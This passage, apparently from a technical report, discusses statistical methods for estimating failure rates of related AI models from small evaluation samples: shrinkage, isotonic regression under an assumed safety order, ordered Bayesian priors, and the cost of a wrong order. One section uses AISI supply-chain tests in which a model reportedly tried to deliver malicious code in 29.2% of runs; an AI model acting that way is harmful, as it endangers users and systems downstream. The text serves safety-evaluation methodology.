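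Their remedy is to limit how far any estimate can move. It moves towards the shrunken value as before, but stops once it is a set number of standard errors from the raw value. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors for the baseball data, the highest possible risk for any one player fell from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw value, and the method kept 80% of the saving in total risk. Clemente's estimate became 35.1%, very close to his later average. The limit has a cost, though. The largest error in this sample belonged to another player, Thurman Munson, whose early results were unusually poor by chance, and limiting the shrinkage raised his error from 1.08 to 1.49 standard errors. (His raw average was off by 2.17.)

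A prior with heavy tails works in a similar way. It allows for a few extreme members, so a value far from the rest moves proportionally less towards the common rate. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses a Student-t distribution for this reason when comparing two machine-learning classifiers across many data sets. It also proves that shrinkage can lower the squared error when repeated test results are correlated.

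With 40 runs, neither method can distinguish an extreme result caused by an unusual model from one caused by chance. An evaluator with other evidence that a model is different can leave it out of the pooling.

### Pooling in AI evaluations

AI evaluators already use hierarchical models, but mostly to pool results over tasks or prompts. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's framework, which is the most general. It groups repeated runs by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain, and several AI models may answer the same questions. The estimates at each level draw on related groups, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark affects the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues say that this gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

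The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the same work, describes three demonstrations. The first estimates one model's performance on benchmarks of different lengths. The second compares two models over several subdomains and finds differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests, with more detail about their uncertainty. The third covers four models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where models solved some tasks every time and others never. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a plain binomial one. The demonstrations use real benchmark results whose true rates are unknown, so they can't show how much pooling reduces the error.

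Two later papers do report measured gains. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, pool results only within groups of similarly worded prompts, giving all the prompts in a group the same success rate. They ran each of two 2.8-billion-parameter language models 25 times on each of four sets of attack prompts. Their method reduced the mean absolute error in predicting results held back from the fitting by 4% to 73%. They also found that treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping also changed some overall rates, in one case from 31% to about 26%, but the improved predictions don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

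*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) pools across the questions within one combination of model and task to decide when an evaluator can stop testing. Pilditch compared the estimates available at the stopping point with those from full evaluations, most of which had 200 questions and 10 repeats per question. Across nine settings, stopping early reduced the number of runs by between 57% and 97% and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch used a model in which the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), vary normally between questions, because it was computationally more reliable than the beta-binomial model. The method also tightens its precision requirement fivefold when a measured rate falls below 1%, so that an evaluator doesn't stop before a rare event has had a chance to appear.

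The gains measured in these two papers come from pooling results within a single model. HiBayES can also pool across models, and Luettgau and colleagues suggest that models from one developer might perform similarly, but the demonstrations don't isolate the benefit of pooling across models. The best support for shrinkage in a family of related models is still the theory and examples like the baseball data.

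### Whether one model's results should change another's estimate

Stein's theorem holds even when the means describe unrelated things, so shrinkage still lowers the total risk. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, repeats an example from Efron and Morris that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages, so the estimate for the cars depends on the baseball players' averages.

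Vassend and colleagues conclude that a good estimate depends on the investigator's goal as well as on the evidence. They imagine two investigators with the same data and background knowledge. One wants to minimise the total error over three problems and so should shrink the estimates, while the other cares about each problem separately and so should keep the raw values. Vassend and colleagues call this view holistic pragmatism, because whether to treat the problems as a whole is a practical choice.

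The view conflicts with common forms of Bayesianism. A Bayesian who considers two quantities unrelated gets no information about one from data on the other, and adding their losses together doesn't change that. A Bayesian with a fixed loss function also can't revise an estimate merely because she has started to care about the total loss. Vassend and colleagues think she must either reject Stein's argument or treat her prior as a tool for getting accurate results rather than a statement of what she believes.

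Perlman and Chaudhuri oppose shrinkage unless the investigator has prior information that singles out a target. They show that a badly chosen target, such as a random point near the data, can make the estimates worse than the raw values. Vassend and colleagues answer that a target only needs to be stable from sample to sample. The econometrician Aris Spanos objects to any biased estimator because he holds that estimation should aim to find the true value. Vassend and colleagues reply that no estimator can be expected to find the true value exactly from finite data, so a smaller expected error is a reasonable aim.

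A further difficulty, which Vassend and colleagues raise themselves, is that the result depends on how the investigator records the data. In the five-model example, the James–Stein weight of 0.15 lowers model 5's failure rate from 20% to 18.3%. If an evaluator instead recorded model 5's success rate of 80% alongside the other models' failure rates, the 80% would shrink towards an average of 20.5%, and model 5's implied failure rate would rise from 20% to about 20.5%. The change is small because the five numbers are now far apart, which reduces the weight to less than 1%. Recording failure rates for all five models is more sensible because related models probably have similar failure rates. The theorem doesn't provide this reason, since for normal data it applies equally to both ways of recording.

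For failure counts, Gutmann's theorem removes the main argument for holistic pragmatism. Ms. Multi-Tasker has no rule that lowers her total risk for all possible rates, so her goal alone gives her no reason to shrink. Vassend and colleagues cite Gutmann in a footnote, but their leading examples, batting averages and shares of cars, are proportions from finite samples. Stein's theorem applies to these only through a normal approximation. The baseball predictions improved because the players had similar abilities.

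An evaluator who believes that related AI models are alike can therefore justify shrinkage in the ordinary Bayesian way. Vassend and colleagues also accept this justification, and they consider pooling objectively better when the quantities are so similar that it does not noticeably raise the risk of any individual estimate.

*Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* (Shetty, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay, 2024) separates what the data are evidence for from what an investigator should believe. This distinction helps explain what pooling changes. Model 1's 40 runs without a failure are about 8 times as probable if its true failure rate is 2% as they are if it is 7%. That ratio measures the evidence, and it stays the same however often the other models fail. The other models' results can affect only how plausible each rate was before Model 1's runs are considered.

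However, the common prior treats the five models as interchangeable before testing, so it moves the estimates for models 1 and 5 towards the same 8.5%. An evaluator who knows the order has a reason to doubt this prior, because they already believe that model 1 fails least and model 5 most.

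## Combining a known order with shrinkage

An evaluator who knows the order of several models' failure rates and expects the rates to be similar can use both pieces of information. The simplest way is to shrink the raw rates and then impose the order. James–Stein-type estimators for ordered means impose the order first, then shrink less if imposing the order has pooled many models. A Bayesian can instead choose a prior that allows only ordered rates, but the most obvious prior of this kind can give worse estimates than the raw rates even when the order is correct.

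### Shrinking first, then imposing the order

Empirical Bayes shrinkage leaves models 2, 3 and 4 of the five-model example in the wrong order, at 11.4%, 7.8% and 4.2%. Pooling replaces all three estimates with their average, 7.8%. The last column of the table shows the total squared error, in squared percentage points, if the true rates are 5%, 12%, 13%, 14% and 20%.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total squared error |
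|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 20% | 188 |
| Shrinkage only | 2.4% | 11.4% | 7.8% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 141 |
| Order only | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 20% | 118 |
| Shrinkage, then order | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 16.7% | 101 |

If the order is correct, imposing it can't increase the total squared error of the shrunken estimates, because the projection argument applies to any starting estimates.

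When all models have the same number of runs, the evaluator can impose the order before or after shrinking and get the same answer, because shrinkage moves every estimate the same fraction of the way to the same value. With unequal numbers of runs, shrinking last can break the order again. In the earlier example of a new model with 4 failures in 40 runs and a predecessor with 20 in 400, pooling gives both models an estimate of 5.5%. A beta prior with a mean of 8.5%, worth 16 imaginary runs, then moves the new model's estimate to 6.3% but the old one's only to 5.6%. Shrinking first gives 9.6% and 5.1%, and pooling these, with the imaginary runs included, gives 5.7% for both.

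If the models have equal true rates, the total risk is the risk from the observed average plus the scatter of the estimates around it, because neither pooling nor shrinkage towards that average changes it. With five models and raw rates of variance σ², the average contributes σ² and the scatter of the isotonic estimates contributes 1.28σ², for a total of 2.28σ². Moving every estimate 28% of the way to the average multiplies the scatter by 0.72², which reduces the total to 1.67σ². The same shrinkage applied to the raw rates would give 3.07σ², and the raw rates alone have a total risk of 5σ².

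Shrinking by a fixed 28% is too much for a family with very different failure rates. If the true rates are so far apart that the raw rates nearly always come out in order, knowing the order does not improve the estimates, and the shrinkage increases the total risk once the standard deviation of the true rates exceeds about 2.2σ. Estimating the amount of shrinkage from the data reduces this danger.

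A related problem is to estimate the failure rate of the worst model in a family without knowing which model that is. Malinovsky and Rinott (2009), in *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model*, show that this takes less shrinkage than estimating each model's rate separately. On average, the highest raw value overestimates the worst model's rate, while the highest value after the shrinkage best for separate estimates underestimates it. For families of more than about 25 models, they recommend a weight of √γ on the sorted raw values, where γ is the best weight for separate estimates. With γ = 0.72, each sorted value would move 15% of the way to the average instead of 28%.

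### James–Stein estimators for ordered means

Shrinking the isotonic estimate can lower its total risk for every set of true values that fits the order, if the raw values are independent and normal with the same known variance σ². Let s be the number of distinct values in the isotonic estimate q̂, let t be a target chosen before seeing the data, and let S = Σ(q̂ᵢ − t)². The improved estimator is

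Tᵢ = t + (1 − c(s − 2)σ²/S)(q̂ᵢ − t) if s is at least 3, and Tᵢ = q̂ᵢ otherwise

*Estimation of a location parameter with restrictions or “vague information”* (Fourdrinier, Strawderman and Wells, 2006) proves that estimators of this form dominate the isotonic estimate for any constant c between 0 and 2. The proof uses zero as the target, but the result also holds for a target t because subtracting t from every value doesn't change their order. The constant can also be a smooth function that rises with S, as long as it stays between 0 and 2. The theorem also covers partial orders, with s as the number of separate blocks.

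The proof groups the possible samples by which models the isotonic estimate pools. Within a group, the estimate consists of s block averages, and moving these averages toward or away from the target never changes the blocks. Stein's calculation therefore works within each group, with s in place of the number of models. As in ordinary James–Stein estimation, there is no improvement when s is 1 or 2. With c = 1, the reduction in risk is the expected value of (s − 2)²σ⁴/S, counting only samples with s ≥ 3.

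For normal data with means that can't be negative, Chang's 1982 estimator shrinks the raw values only when none of them is negative. Sengupta and Sen showed in 1991 that an estimator can also shrink when some values are negative, provided at least three are positive. Fourdrinier and colleagues extended the method to unknown variances and to a wider class of error distributions that are symmetric in all directions.

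The next table gives exact total risks for normal data with c = 1 when all the true values are equal. Shrinking towards the observed average replaces s − 2 with s − 3, much as it does without the order.

| Estimator | Five models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 5.00σ² | 20.00σ² |
| James–Stein towards the observed average, without the order | 3.00σ² | 3.00σ² |
| Isotonic | 2.28σ² | 3.60σ² |
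| Isotonic, then shrunk towards the observed average | 2.18σ² | 2.72σ² |
| Isotonic, then shrunk towards the true common value | 1.80σ² | 1.95σ² |

For five models, shrinkage improves only slightly on the isotonic estimate unless the evaluator has a good target in advance. Only 38% of samples have three or more distinct isotonic values, and only 9% have the four needed to shrink towards the observed average. Moving every estimate by a fixed 28% does better here, but it isn't guaranteed to do so when the true values differ.

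The five-model example has three distinct isotonic values, so shrinking them towards the observed average would change nothing. Suppose instead that the evaluator chose a target of 10% before the test and treats the raw rates as normal with the pooled variance of 19.4 squared percentage points. The estimates then move 9% of the way to the target and become 0.9%, 7.7%, 7.7%, 7.7% and 19.1%.

The shrinkage target can differ between models. The isotonic estimate tends to be too low at the bottom of the order and too high at the top, a problem known as spiking. Statisticians have proposed modified estimates that correct this. Amirdjanova and Woodroofe (2004), in *Shrinkage estimation for convex polyhedral cones*, showed that shrinking the isotonic estimate towards such modified estimates can reduce its mean squared error.

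An evaluator who cares about only one model can also adjust the weight given to the other models' data. With two models, the isotonic estimate for model 1 either ignores model 2's runs or gives each of them the same weight as one of model 1's own, depending on which raw rate is higher. In *Combining Sample Information in Estimating Ordered Normal Means*, van Eeden and Zidek (1998) propose a weighted likelihood for two ordered normal means that can give the second sample an intermediate weight. They choose the weight by Akaike's entropy criterion, which measures how well a fitted distribution should predict new data.

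These theorems assume normal data, so they don't apply exactly to failure counts, whose variance depends on the failure rate. But in 1982 Sackrowitz published procedures that improve on the isotonic estimate for ordered binomial rates, so improvement is possible without a normal approximation.

### Priors that allow only ordered rates

A Bayesian evaluator can include the order in the prior by giving zero probability to every set of rates that violates it. With a uniform prior over the ordered sets, the posterior density after aᵢ failures in nᵢ runs is proportional to

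p1^a1 (1 − p1)^(n1 − a1) × ... × pk^ak (1 − pk)^(nk − ak), for p1 ≤ p2 ≤ ... ≤ pk

and is zero elsewhere. The estimates are the posterior means, which respect the order too.

Without the order, each rate would have its own beta posterior, with parameters aᵢ + 1 and nᵢ − aᵢ + 1. The simplest way to sample from the ordered posterior is to draw one rate from each beta distribution and keep the set only if it is in order. This wastes most of the draws, because if five models have identical results, only one set in 120 is in order. Gibbs sampling avoids the waste by updating one rate at a time:

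1. Start with any ordered set of rates.
2. Draw a new rate for model 1 from its beta distribution, restricted to values no higher than model 2's current rate.
3. Do the same for each later model, restricting its rate to values between the current rates of its two neighbours.
4. Repeat for many rounds, discard the early ones, and average the rest.

Taylor, Wang and Li (2007), in *Analysis on binary responses with ordered covariates and missing data*, use this method for a partial order. Each group's new rate must then be higher than the current rate of every group ranked below it and lower than that of every group ranked above it. They typically draw 2,500 samples and discard the first 500.

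Statisticians have used such priors for binomial rates for decades. *Restricted Bayes Estimates for Binomial Parameters* (Broffitt, 1987) developed estimates for any restricted set of rates and applied them to a bioassay, a test of how organisms respond to increasing doses. One version assumed that the response rates rise with the dose, and another also assumed that they follow an S-shaped curve. Broffitt cites a 1977 note by Smith on reliability growth during a development testing programme, where engineers test successive versions of a product and expect each to fail less often than the last. An evaluator might expect the same of successive AI models.

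### Five models with no failures

A uniform prior over ordered rates can create large differences between models with identical results. Suppose five models each have no failures in 10 runs. Without the order, a uniform prior for each model gives every model a beta posterior with parameters 1 and 11, whose mean is 1/12, or 8.3%. With the order, the posterior is the distribution of five independent draws from that beta distribution, sorted so that the lowest belongs to model 1 and the highest to model 5. For model j, the posterior mean is

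1 − (55/56 × 44/45 × 33/34 × 22/23 × 11/12, keeping only the first j factors)

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10 runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform prior, no order | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Uniform prior over ordered rates | 1.8% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 18.3% |

Model 1's estimate is 1/56 and model 5's is ten times as high. If none of the models ever fails, more testing moves all the estimates towards zero, but the ratio of model 5's estimate to model 1's rises towards 11.4.

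The differences come from the prior. Independent draws are never exactly equal and are rarely all close together, and the order determines which model gets which draw. Before any testing, the five models' average failure rates under the uniform ordered prior are 16.7%, 33.3%, 50%, 66.7% and 83.3%. The probability that all five rates lie within 10 percentage points of each other is 5 × 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.1⁵, or about 1 in 2,200. This prior therefore doesn't describe the beliefs of an evaluator who thinks five related models might well be equally safe.

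Listing more models also changes the estimates, even without new data. If model 5 is the only model, no failures in 10 runs give it an estimated failure rate of 8.3%. If the evaluator adds four untested models and assumes that they are safer, model 5's estimate rises to 5/16, or 31%. *Bayesian Model-Building by Pure Thought* (Gelman, 1996) discusses a similar problem for a time series that always increases, where the Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior depends on the scale of estimation. For a family of AI models, the corresponding choice is how many versions to include.

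The problem occurs with normal priors as well as uniform ones. *Prior choice for ordered inverse transformed parameters*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, describes how a normal prior on ordered parameters produces a "uniform repulsion" between them. It contrasts this with a prior on the differences between neighbouring parameters, which lets the investigator state directly how large the gaps are likely to be.

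These artificial gaps can make the ordered estimates much less accurate than the raw rates. Suppose all five models have a true failure rate of 1%. There is a 60.5% chance of no failures in the 50 runs, and in that case the ordered Bayesian estimates have a total squared error of 438 squared percentage points. Their total risk is therefore at least 265, more than five times the raw rates' 49.5. Part of the error comes from using a uniform prior for rare failures, since the unordered Bayesian estimates have a total squared error of 269 in the same sample. Imposing the order adds the other 169, even though equal rates are consistent with it.

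With normal data, the Bayesian estimate from the uniform ordered prior never has a higher total risk than the raw values if the order is true. But when all the true values are equal, the two risks are the same. For five models, both are then 5σ², compared with 2.28σ² for the isotonic estimate. In this case, the order reduces the variance of the Bayesian estimates, but the prior also pushes them apart, which adds an equal amount of squared bias. *Stein Phenomenon in Estimation of Means Restricted to a Polyhedral Convex Cone* shows that for three or more means, a shrinkage estimator improves on this Bayesian estimate too.

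### Priors that allow nearly equal rates

The remedy is a prior that treats the spread of the rates as unknown. In a hierarchical version, the rates come from a beta distribution with unknown mean μ and an unknown number of imaginary runs M, and the evaluator keeps only sets of rates that follow the known order. A large M means the rates are close together. If the models have similar results, the posterior favours large values of M, which moves the estimates towards each other.

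A simpler prior shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the evaluator gives 50% probability to all five rates being equal, with a uniform prior on their common value, and 50% to the uniform ordered prior. The average probability of no failures in fifty runs, ten per model, is 1/51 if the rates are equal and (1/11)⁵, or 1 in 161,051, under the ordered prior. The data favour equal rates by a factor of about 3,200, so every model's estimate is 1.9%. Even if the prior probability of equal rates is only 1%, the estimates range from just 1.9% for model 1 to 2.4% for model 5.

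Taylor and colleagues mention earlier work by Neelon and Dunson, who used priors that give neighbouring rates a positive probability of being equal. These priors allow some models to be tied while others differ, which is more flexible than requiring the rates to be either all equal or all different. At the time, they covered only simple orders.

Taylor and colleagues also adapt a hybrid method, again from Dunson and Neelon. It samples sets of rates from the posterior computed without the order, replaces each set with its isotonic estimate, and averages the results. Models with identical data still get different estimates, but the differences are smaller than under the ordered prior because many of the isotonic estimates contain ties. For two models with identical data, the difference is exactly half as large. Taylor and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the hybrid corresponds to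 any statistical model.

### Simulations with a true order

Taylor and colleagues compared these methods on simulated binomial data from six groups, arranged in three rows and two columns so that the true rates rise along every row and column. In one setting, the rates were 20% and 40% in the first row, 40% and 60% in the second, and 60% and 80% in the third. They generated 200 data sets, spreading 60 or 300 observations at random over the groups, an average of 10 or 50 per group. The table gives the mean squared error, summed over the six groups, in squared percentage points.

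| Method | 60 observations | 300 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 1,349 | 282 |
| Bayes without the order | 961 | 263 |
| Isotonic | 961 | 269 |
| Two imaginary observations per group, then isotonic | 752 | 173 |
| Bayes with an ordered prior | 585 | 198 |
| Hybrid | 513 | 224 |

At 60 observations, the isotonic estimate reduced the error of the raw rates by 29% and the hybrid reduced it by 62%. At 300, the isotonic estimate was only 5% better than the raw rates. (The figure of 173 is doubtful, because the variances reported for the same method imply a total nearer 230.)

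The ordered prior performed well partly because the true rates were far apart, as it assumes, and because it was centred on those rates, according to Taylor and colleagues' description. A real evaluator wouldn't know them. Even so, its estimates were biased by an average of 4.8 percentage points at 60 observations, compared with 1.2 for the isotonic estimate and 1.4 for the hybrid. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 81% of samples for one group, while the hybrid's contained it in at least 95% for every group.

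In another setting, two of the six true rates were almost equal, at 90% and 91%. The ordered prior tended to estimate the first well below 90% and the second above 91%, creating the same kind of artificial gap as in the example with no failures. It still had the lowest total error of the methods tested on 300 complete observations, at 169, compared with 187 for the hybrid, 207 for the isotonic estimate and 239 for the raw rates. A method with a low total error can therefore still give heavily biased estimates for two similar models. Taylor and colleagues found no method that was best in every setting, but considered the hybrid reasonable across a range of conditions.

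### Which method suits which failure rates

If the true rates are probably close together, two good choices are to shrink the estimates and then impose the order, or to use an ordered hierarchical prior. Both can make the estimates nearly equal when the data don't indicate that the rates differ. A uniform ordered prior is a poor choice for such a family, especially when failures are rare. It is better suited to rates spread over a wide range, as in the simulations by Taylor and colleagues.

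If one model is much more dangerous than the rest and the evaluator has correctly placed it last, using the isotonic estimate alone is safer than adding shrinkage. Suppose four models have a true failure rate of 5% and the fifth has a rate of 30%, with 40 runs each. Isotonic regression almost never pools the fifth model with the others, so its estimate still averages about 30%, but shrinkage would lower it. Using the order also reduces the combined risk of the other four estimates from 47.5 to about 24.7 squared percentage points.

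Using the order can only lower the estimate for the model that the evaluator believes is safest, while shrinkage usually raises it. In the five-model example, combining the two methods gives model 1 the same 2.4% estimate as shrinkage alone, so this estimate is only as reliable as the estimated amount of shrinkage.

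## What happens when the assumed order is wrong

An isotonic estimate based on a wrong order can have a higher total risk than the raw rates, and its error doesn't vanish as the samples grow. But with small samples, using a slightly wrong order still lowers the total risk. For two models, it raises the total risk if the model assumed to have the lower failure rate actually has the higher one by more than about 0.84 standard errors of the difference between their raw rates.

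### Break-even reversals for two models

The risk formula for two models with normal errors also covers reversals, because its derivation never uses the sign of the true gap. If model 1 is believed to fail less but actually fails more, d is negative in

total risk = σ²[1 + Φ(d) − dφ(d) + d²Φ(−d)]

As before, d is the gap p2 − p1 divided by the standard error of the difference, and the raw rates have a total risk of 2σ².

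| True gap d | Total risk with the order | Compared with the raw rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50σ² | −25% |
| −0.5 | 1.66σ² | −17% |
| −0.84 | 2.00σ² | 0% |
| −1 | 2.24σ² | +12% |
| −2 | 5.04σ² | +152% |
| −3 | 10.00σ² | +400% |

A small reversal does no harm. The isotonic estimate changes the raw rates only when model 1 failed more often in the sample, and noise usually exaggerates such a difference. Replacing the exaggerated difference with zero brings the estimates closer to the truth on average, unless the true difference is large. When the gap is very small, it hardly matters whether the assumed order is right. For a gap of half a standard error, the total risk is 1.59σ² if the order is right and 1.66σ² if it is wrong.

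For failure rates near 5% and n runs per model, the standard error of the difference is about √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95/n). The break-even reversal is therefore about 4.1 percentage points with 40 runs per model, 2.6 points with 100 and 0.8 points with 1,000. An exact binomial calculation for 40 runs per model gives a similar result. When the true rates are 7% for model 1 and 3% for model 2, a reversal of 4 points, imposing the wrong order lowers the total risk slightly, from 23.6 to 22.9 squared percentage points.

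In this example, the wrong order is still harmful because it almost hides the difference between the models. The isotonic estimates average 4.8% for model 1 and 5.2% for model 2, so the more dangerous model looks slightly safer. The bias is 2.2 points, much larger than the 0.3 points that a correct order caused for true rates of 5% and 10%. An evaluator choosing between the two models would do better with the raw rates, even though the raw rates have no lower total risk.

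### Why more runs make a wrong order worse

As the samples grow, the raw rates approach the true rates of 7% and 3%, but the isotonic estimates both approach 5%. The total squared error of the isotonic estimates is always at least 8 squared percentage points here, half the squared gap between the true rates. The next table uses the normal approximation.

| Runs per model | Raw rates: total risk | Wrong order: total risk |
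|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 8.0 |

If the order had been right, assuming it would have reduced the total risk by 15% with 40 runs and by almost nothing with 1,000. A wrong order also does the least harm in small samples. With large samples, assuming an order can therefore make the estimates much worse and is unlikely to improve them much.

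An evaluator can use the same formula to work out how confident they need to be in an order before imposing it. Suppose two models have failure rates of 2.5% and 7.5%, but the evaluator isn't sure which is which. With 40 runs per model, imposing the more likely order lowers the expected total risk if that order has at least a 56% chance of being right. With 160 runs per model, the chance must be at least 99%. If the gap is exactly one standard error, the risks under a right and a wrong order average 2σ², the same as the risk with no order imposed, so any probability above 50% is enough.

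### A large reversal

In AISI's supply-chain tests, a real example of a large reversal, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. If these were the true rates, and an evaluator with equal samples from each model assumed that the newer model was safer, both estimates would approach the average, about 17.8%. This would understate Astra's failure rate by 11 percentage points and overstate Sol's by as much. With 40 runs each, assuming the wrong order would raise the total risk from 66 to about 296 squared percentage points. With 500 runs each, the total risk would rise from 5 to 265.

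Unequal samples can make the estimate for the new model much less accurate. If the evaluator had 500 runs of Sol and only 40 of Astra, the pooled rate would be about 8%, because most runs would come from the safer model. Astra's estimate would be 21 points too low. Evaluators are likely to have such unequal samples, since the older model has usually had more testing.

### Several models and the nearest ordered rates

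With several models, the harm depends on how far the true rates are from the nearest set of rates that fits the assumed order. Applying the pooling algorithm to the true rates gives that set. Suppose the model believed safest has a true failure rate of 20% and the other four have 5%. Pooling gives all five a rate of 8%, and the isotonic estimate approaches this as the samples grow. If the 20% model were fourth in the order instead, only the last two models would be pooled, at 12.5%, and the estimates for the first three would still approach their true rates.

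Bellec (2015), in *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression*, gives an upper limit on the total risk for any true rates, ordered or not. He assumes independent normal errors with equal variance σ². In the notation used here, for any set of rates u1 ≤ u2 ≤ ... ≤ uk,

total risk ≤ Σ(uᵢ − pᵢ)² + σ² × (sum over the blocks of u of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m)

where a block is a group of m neighbouring models with the same value in u. The first term is the squared distance from the truth to u. The second is the risk that the isotonic estimate would have if u were the truth and the evaluator fitted each block separately. The inequality holds for every u that fits the order, so the evaluator can use the one that gives the lowest total. If u has j blocks, the second term is at most jσ² ln(ek/j), which is the complexity term in Bellec's theorem.

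The proof starts with the fact that the isotonic estimate q̂ is the closest ordered set to the raw rates. If eᵢ is the error in raw rate i, this implies

Σ(q̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² − Σ(uᵢ − pᵢ)² ≤ 2Σeᵢ(q̂ᵢ − uᵢ) − Σ(q̂ᵢ − uᵢ)²

The true rates don't appear on the right-hand side, which depends on how closely the difference between q̂ and u can follow the noise. Within a block of u, that difference must increase along the order, so it can follow only the part of the noise that happens to increase too. The expected size of that part gives the harmonic sum for each block.

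For two models in the wrong order, the nearest ordered rates both equal the average, and the upper limit on the risk is σ²(1.5 + d²), where d is the size of the reversal in standard errors. At a reversal of two standard errors, the limit is 5.50σ² and the exact risk is 5.04σ². The limit guarantees that assuming the order reduces the risk for reversals up to 0.71 standard errors, while the exact break-even point is 0.84.

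A completely wrong order can still help if the models are similar and the samples small. Suppose five models have true rates of 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 3%, the reverse of the assumed order, with 40 runs each. The nearest ordered rates are all 5%, at a squared distance of 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10 squared percentage points. The raw rates have an average variance of 11.8, so their total risk is 59.1. If we treat the errors as normal with that variance, Bellec's inequality limits the isotonic estimate's total risk to 10 + 2.28 × 11.8, or about 37. The wrong order therefore lowers the total risk by at least 37%. With 1,000 runs per model, it would instead raise the total risk from 2.4 to at least 10.

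The gain in this example arises because the models are similar and the isotonic estimate mostly pools them. An evaluator who expects similar failure rates but isn't sure of their order can get the same kind of gain from shrinkage, without favouring any model.

### Limits on the damage

The inequality is "sharp" because the multiplier on the squared distance is 1. According to Bellec, the earlier inequality in *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* had a multiplier of 6 and applied only when the order was true. The squared distance from q̂ to the nearest ordered rates is at most q̂'s squared error minus the squared distance from those rates to the truth. Because the multiplier is 1, this subtraction cancels the distance term in the bound and leaves only the complexity term. The isotonic estimate therefore approaches the nearest ordered rates about as fast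 as it would approach the truth under a correct order.

Bellec also gives a limit that holds with high probability in a single sample, but it is too loose for a small family of models. At 95% probability, one of its terms alone is 12σ², while the total risk of five raw rates is only 5σ².

The isotonic estimate always respects the order, so it can't be closer to the truth than the nearest ordered rates are. It must therefore do worse than the raw rates once the squared distance between those ordered rates and the truth exceeds kσ². *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (Minami, 2019) states a result of this kind for normal errors. Combined with Bellec's inequality, this means that for five models whose nearest ordered rates are all equal, the isotonic estimate is better than the raw rates if the squared distance is below 2.72σ² and worse if it is above 5σ². With failure rates near 5% and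 40 runs each, these limits correspond to typical distances of about 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points per model.

Binomial errors aren't normal, but Zhang's results also allow a wrong order and don't need normality. He splits the error into two parts:

distance from truth to estimate ≤ distance from truth to nearest ordered rates + distance from those rates to the estimate

The distances are root-mean-square errors over the models. More runs reduce only the second part, which Zhang shows falls at the same rate in large families as it would under a true order, apart from constants. He concludes that isotonic estimates are suitable when there is reason to believe the truth is ordered "or nearly so". How close the order must be depends on the noise, so an order that is close enough with 40 runs may not be with 1,000.

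Partial orders have the same weakness. *Isotonic Regression in Multi-Dimensional Spaces and Graphs* (2018) studies estimates built from averages over blocks of a partial order. If the order is wrong, the procedure estimates what it would give on data without noise, which differs from the true values.

### Fitting a trend instead of an order

An evaluator can use a ranking without forcing the estimates to follow it. In a linear logit model, the log-odds of failure change by the same amount at each step in the ranking:

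ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + b × i

The data determine both a and b, and b can be negative. For the five-model example, with 0, 5, 3, 1 and 8 failures in 40 runs each, the fitted rates are 3.4%, 5.1%, 7.5%, 10.9% and 15.6%. If the counts were in the opposite order, the fitted rates would be reversed too, but the isotonic estimate would be 8.5% for every model.

*An empirical comparison of inference using order-restricted and linear logit models* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) compares the two methods for yes-or-no outcomes. Because it compares order-restricted methods with the logit model rather than with raw rates, it is more relevant to how an evaluator should use a ranking than to whether to use one.

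The logit model is less vulnerable to a complete reversal, but it assumes that the log-odds of failure follow a straight line. It therefore can't fit the earlier example, in which four models fail 5% of the time and a fifth fails 30% of the time. The isotonic estimate can follow that jump.

### Dropping doubtful pairs

The simplest protection against a wrong order is to assume less. If the evaluator of the five models isn't sure that model 2 is safer than models 3 and 4, they can leave out those two comparisons and keep the rest. Models 3 and 4 are still out of order, so they are pooled at 5%, but model 2 keeps its raw rate. The estimates become 0%, 12.5%, 5%, 5% and 20%, instead of 0%, 7.5%, 7.5%, 7.5% and 20%.

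Leaving a model out of the order prevents the other models from biasing its estimate, and it increases the total risk fairly little. If five models have equal true rates, the total risk is 5σ² for the raw rates, 2.28σ² when all five models are ordered, and 3.08σ² when one is left out. The evaluator therefore keeps about 70% of the reduction in risk. A new model whose training or purpose differs from that of its predecessors is a good candidate for exclusion.

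Before seeing the results, the evaluator must decide which comparisons to drop. If they drop every comparison that fails in the sample, the remaining ones will already hold there, and the estimates will be the raw failure rates.

### Nearly-isotonic regression

Nearly-isotonic regression penalises estimates that break the order but doesn't forbid them. With equal numbers of runs, it minimises

½Σ(xᵢ − qᵢ)² + λΣ max(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁, 0)

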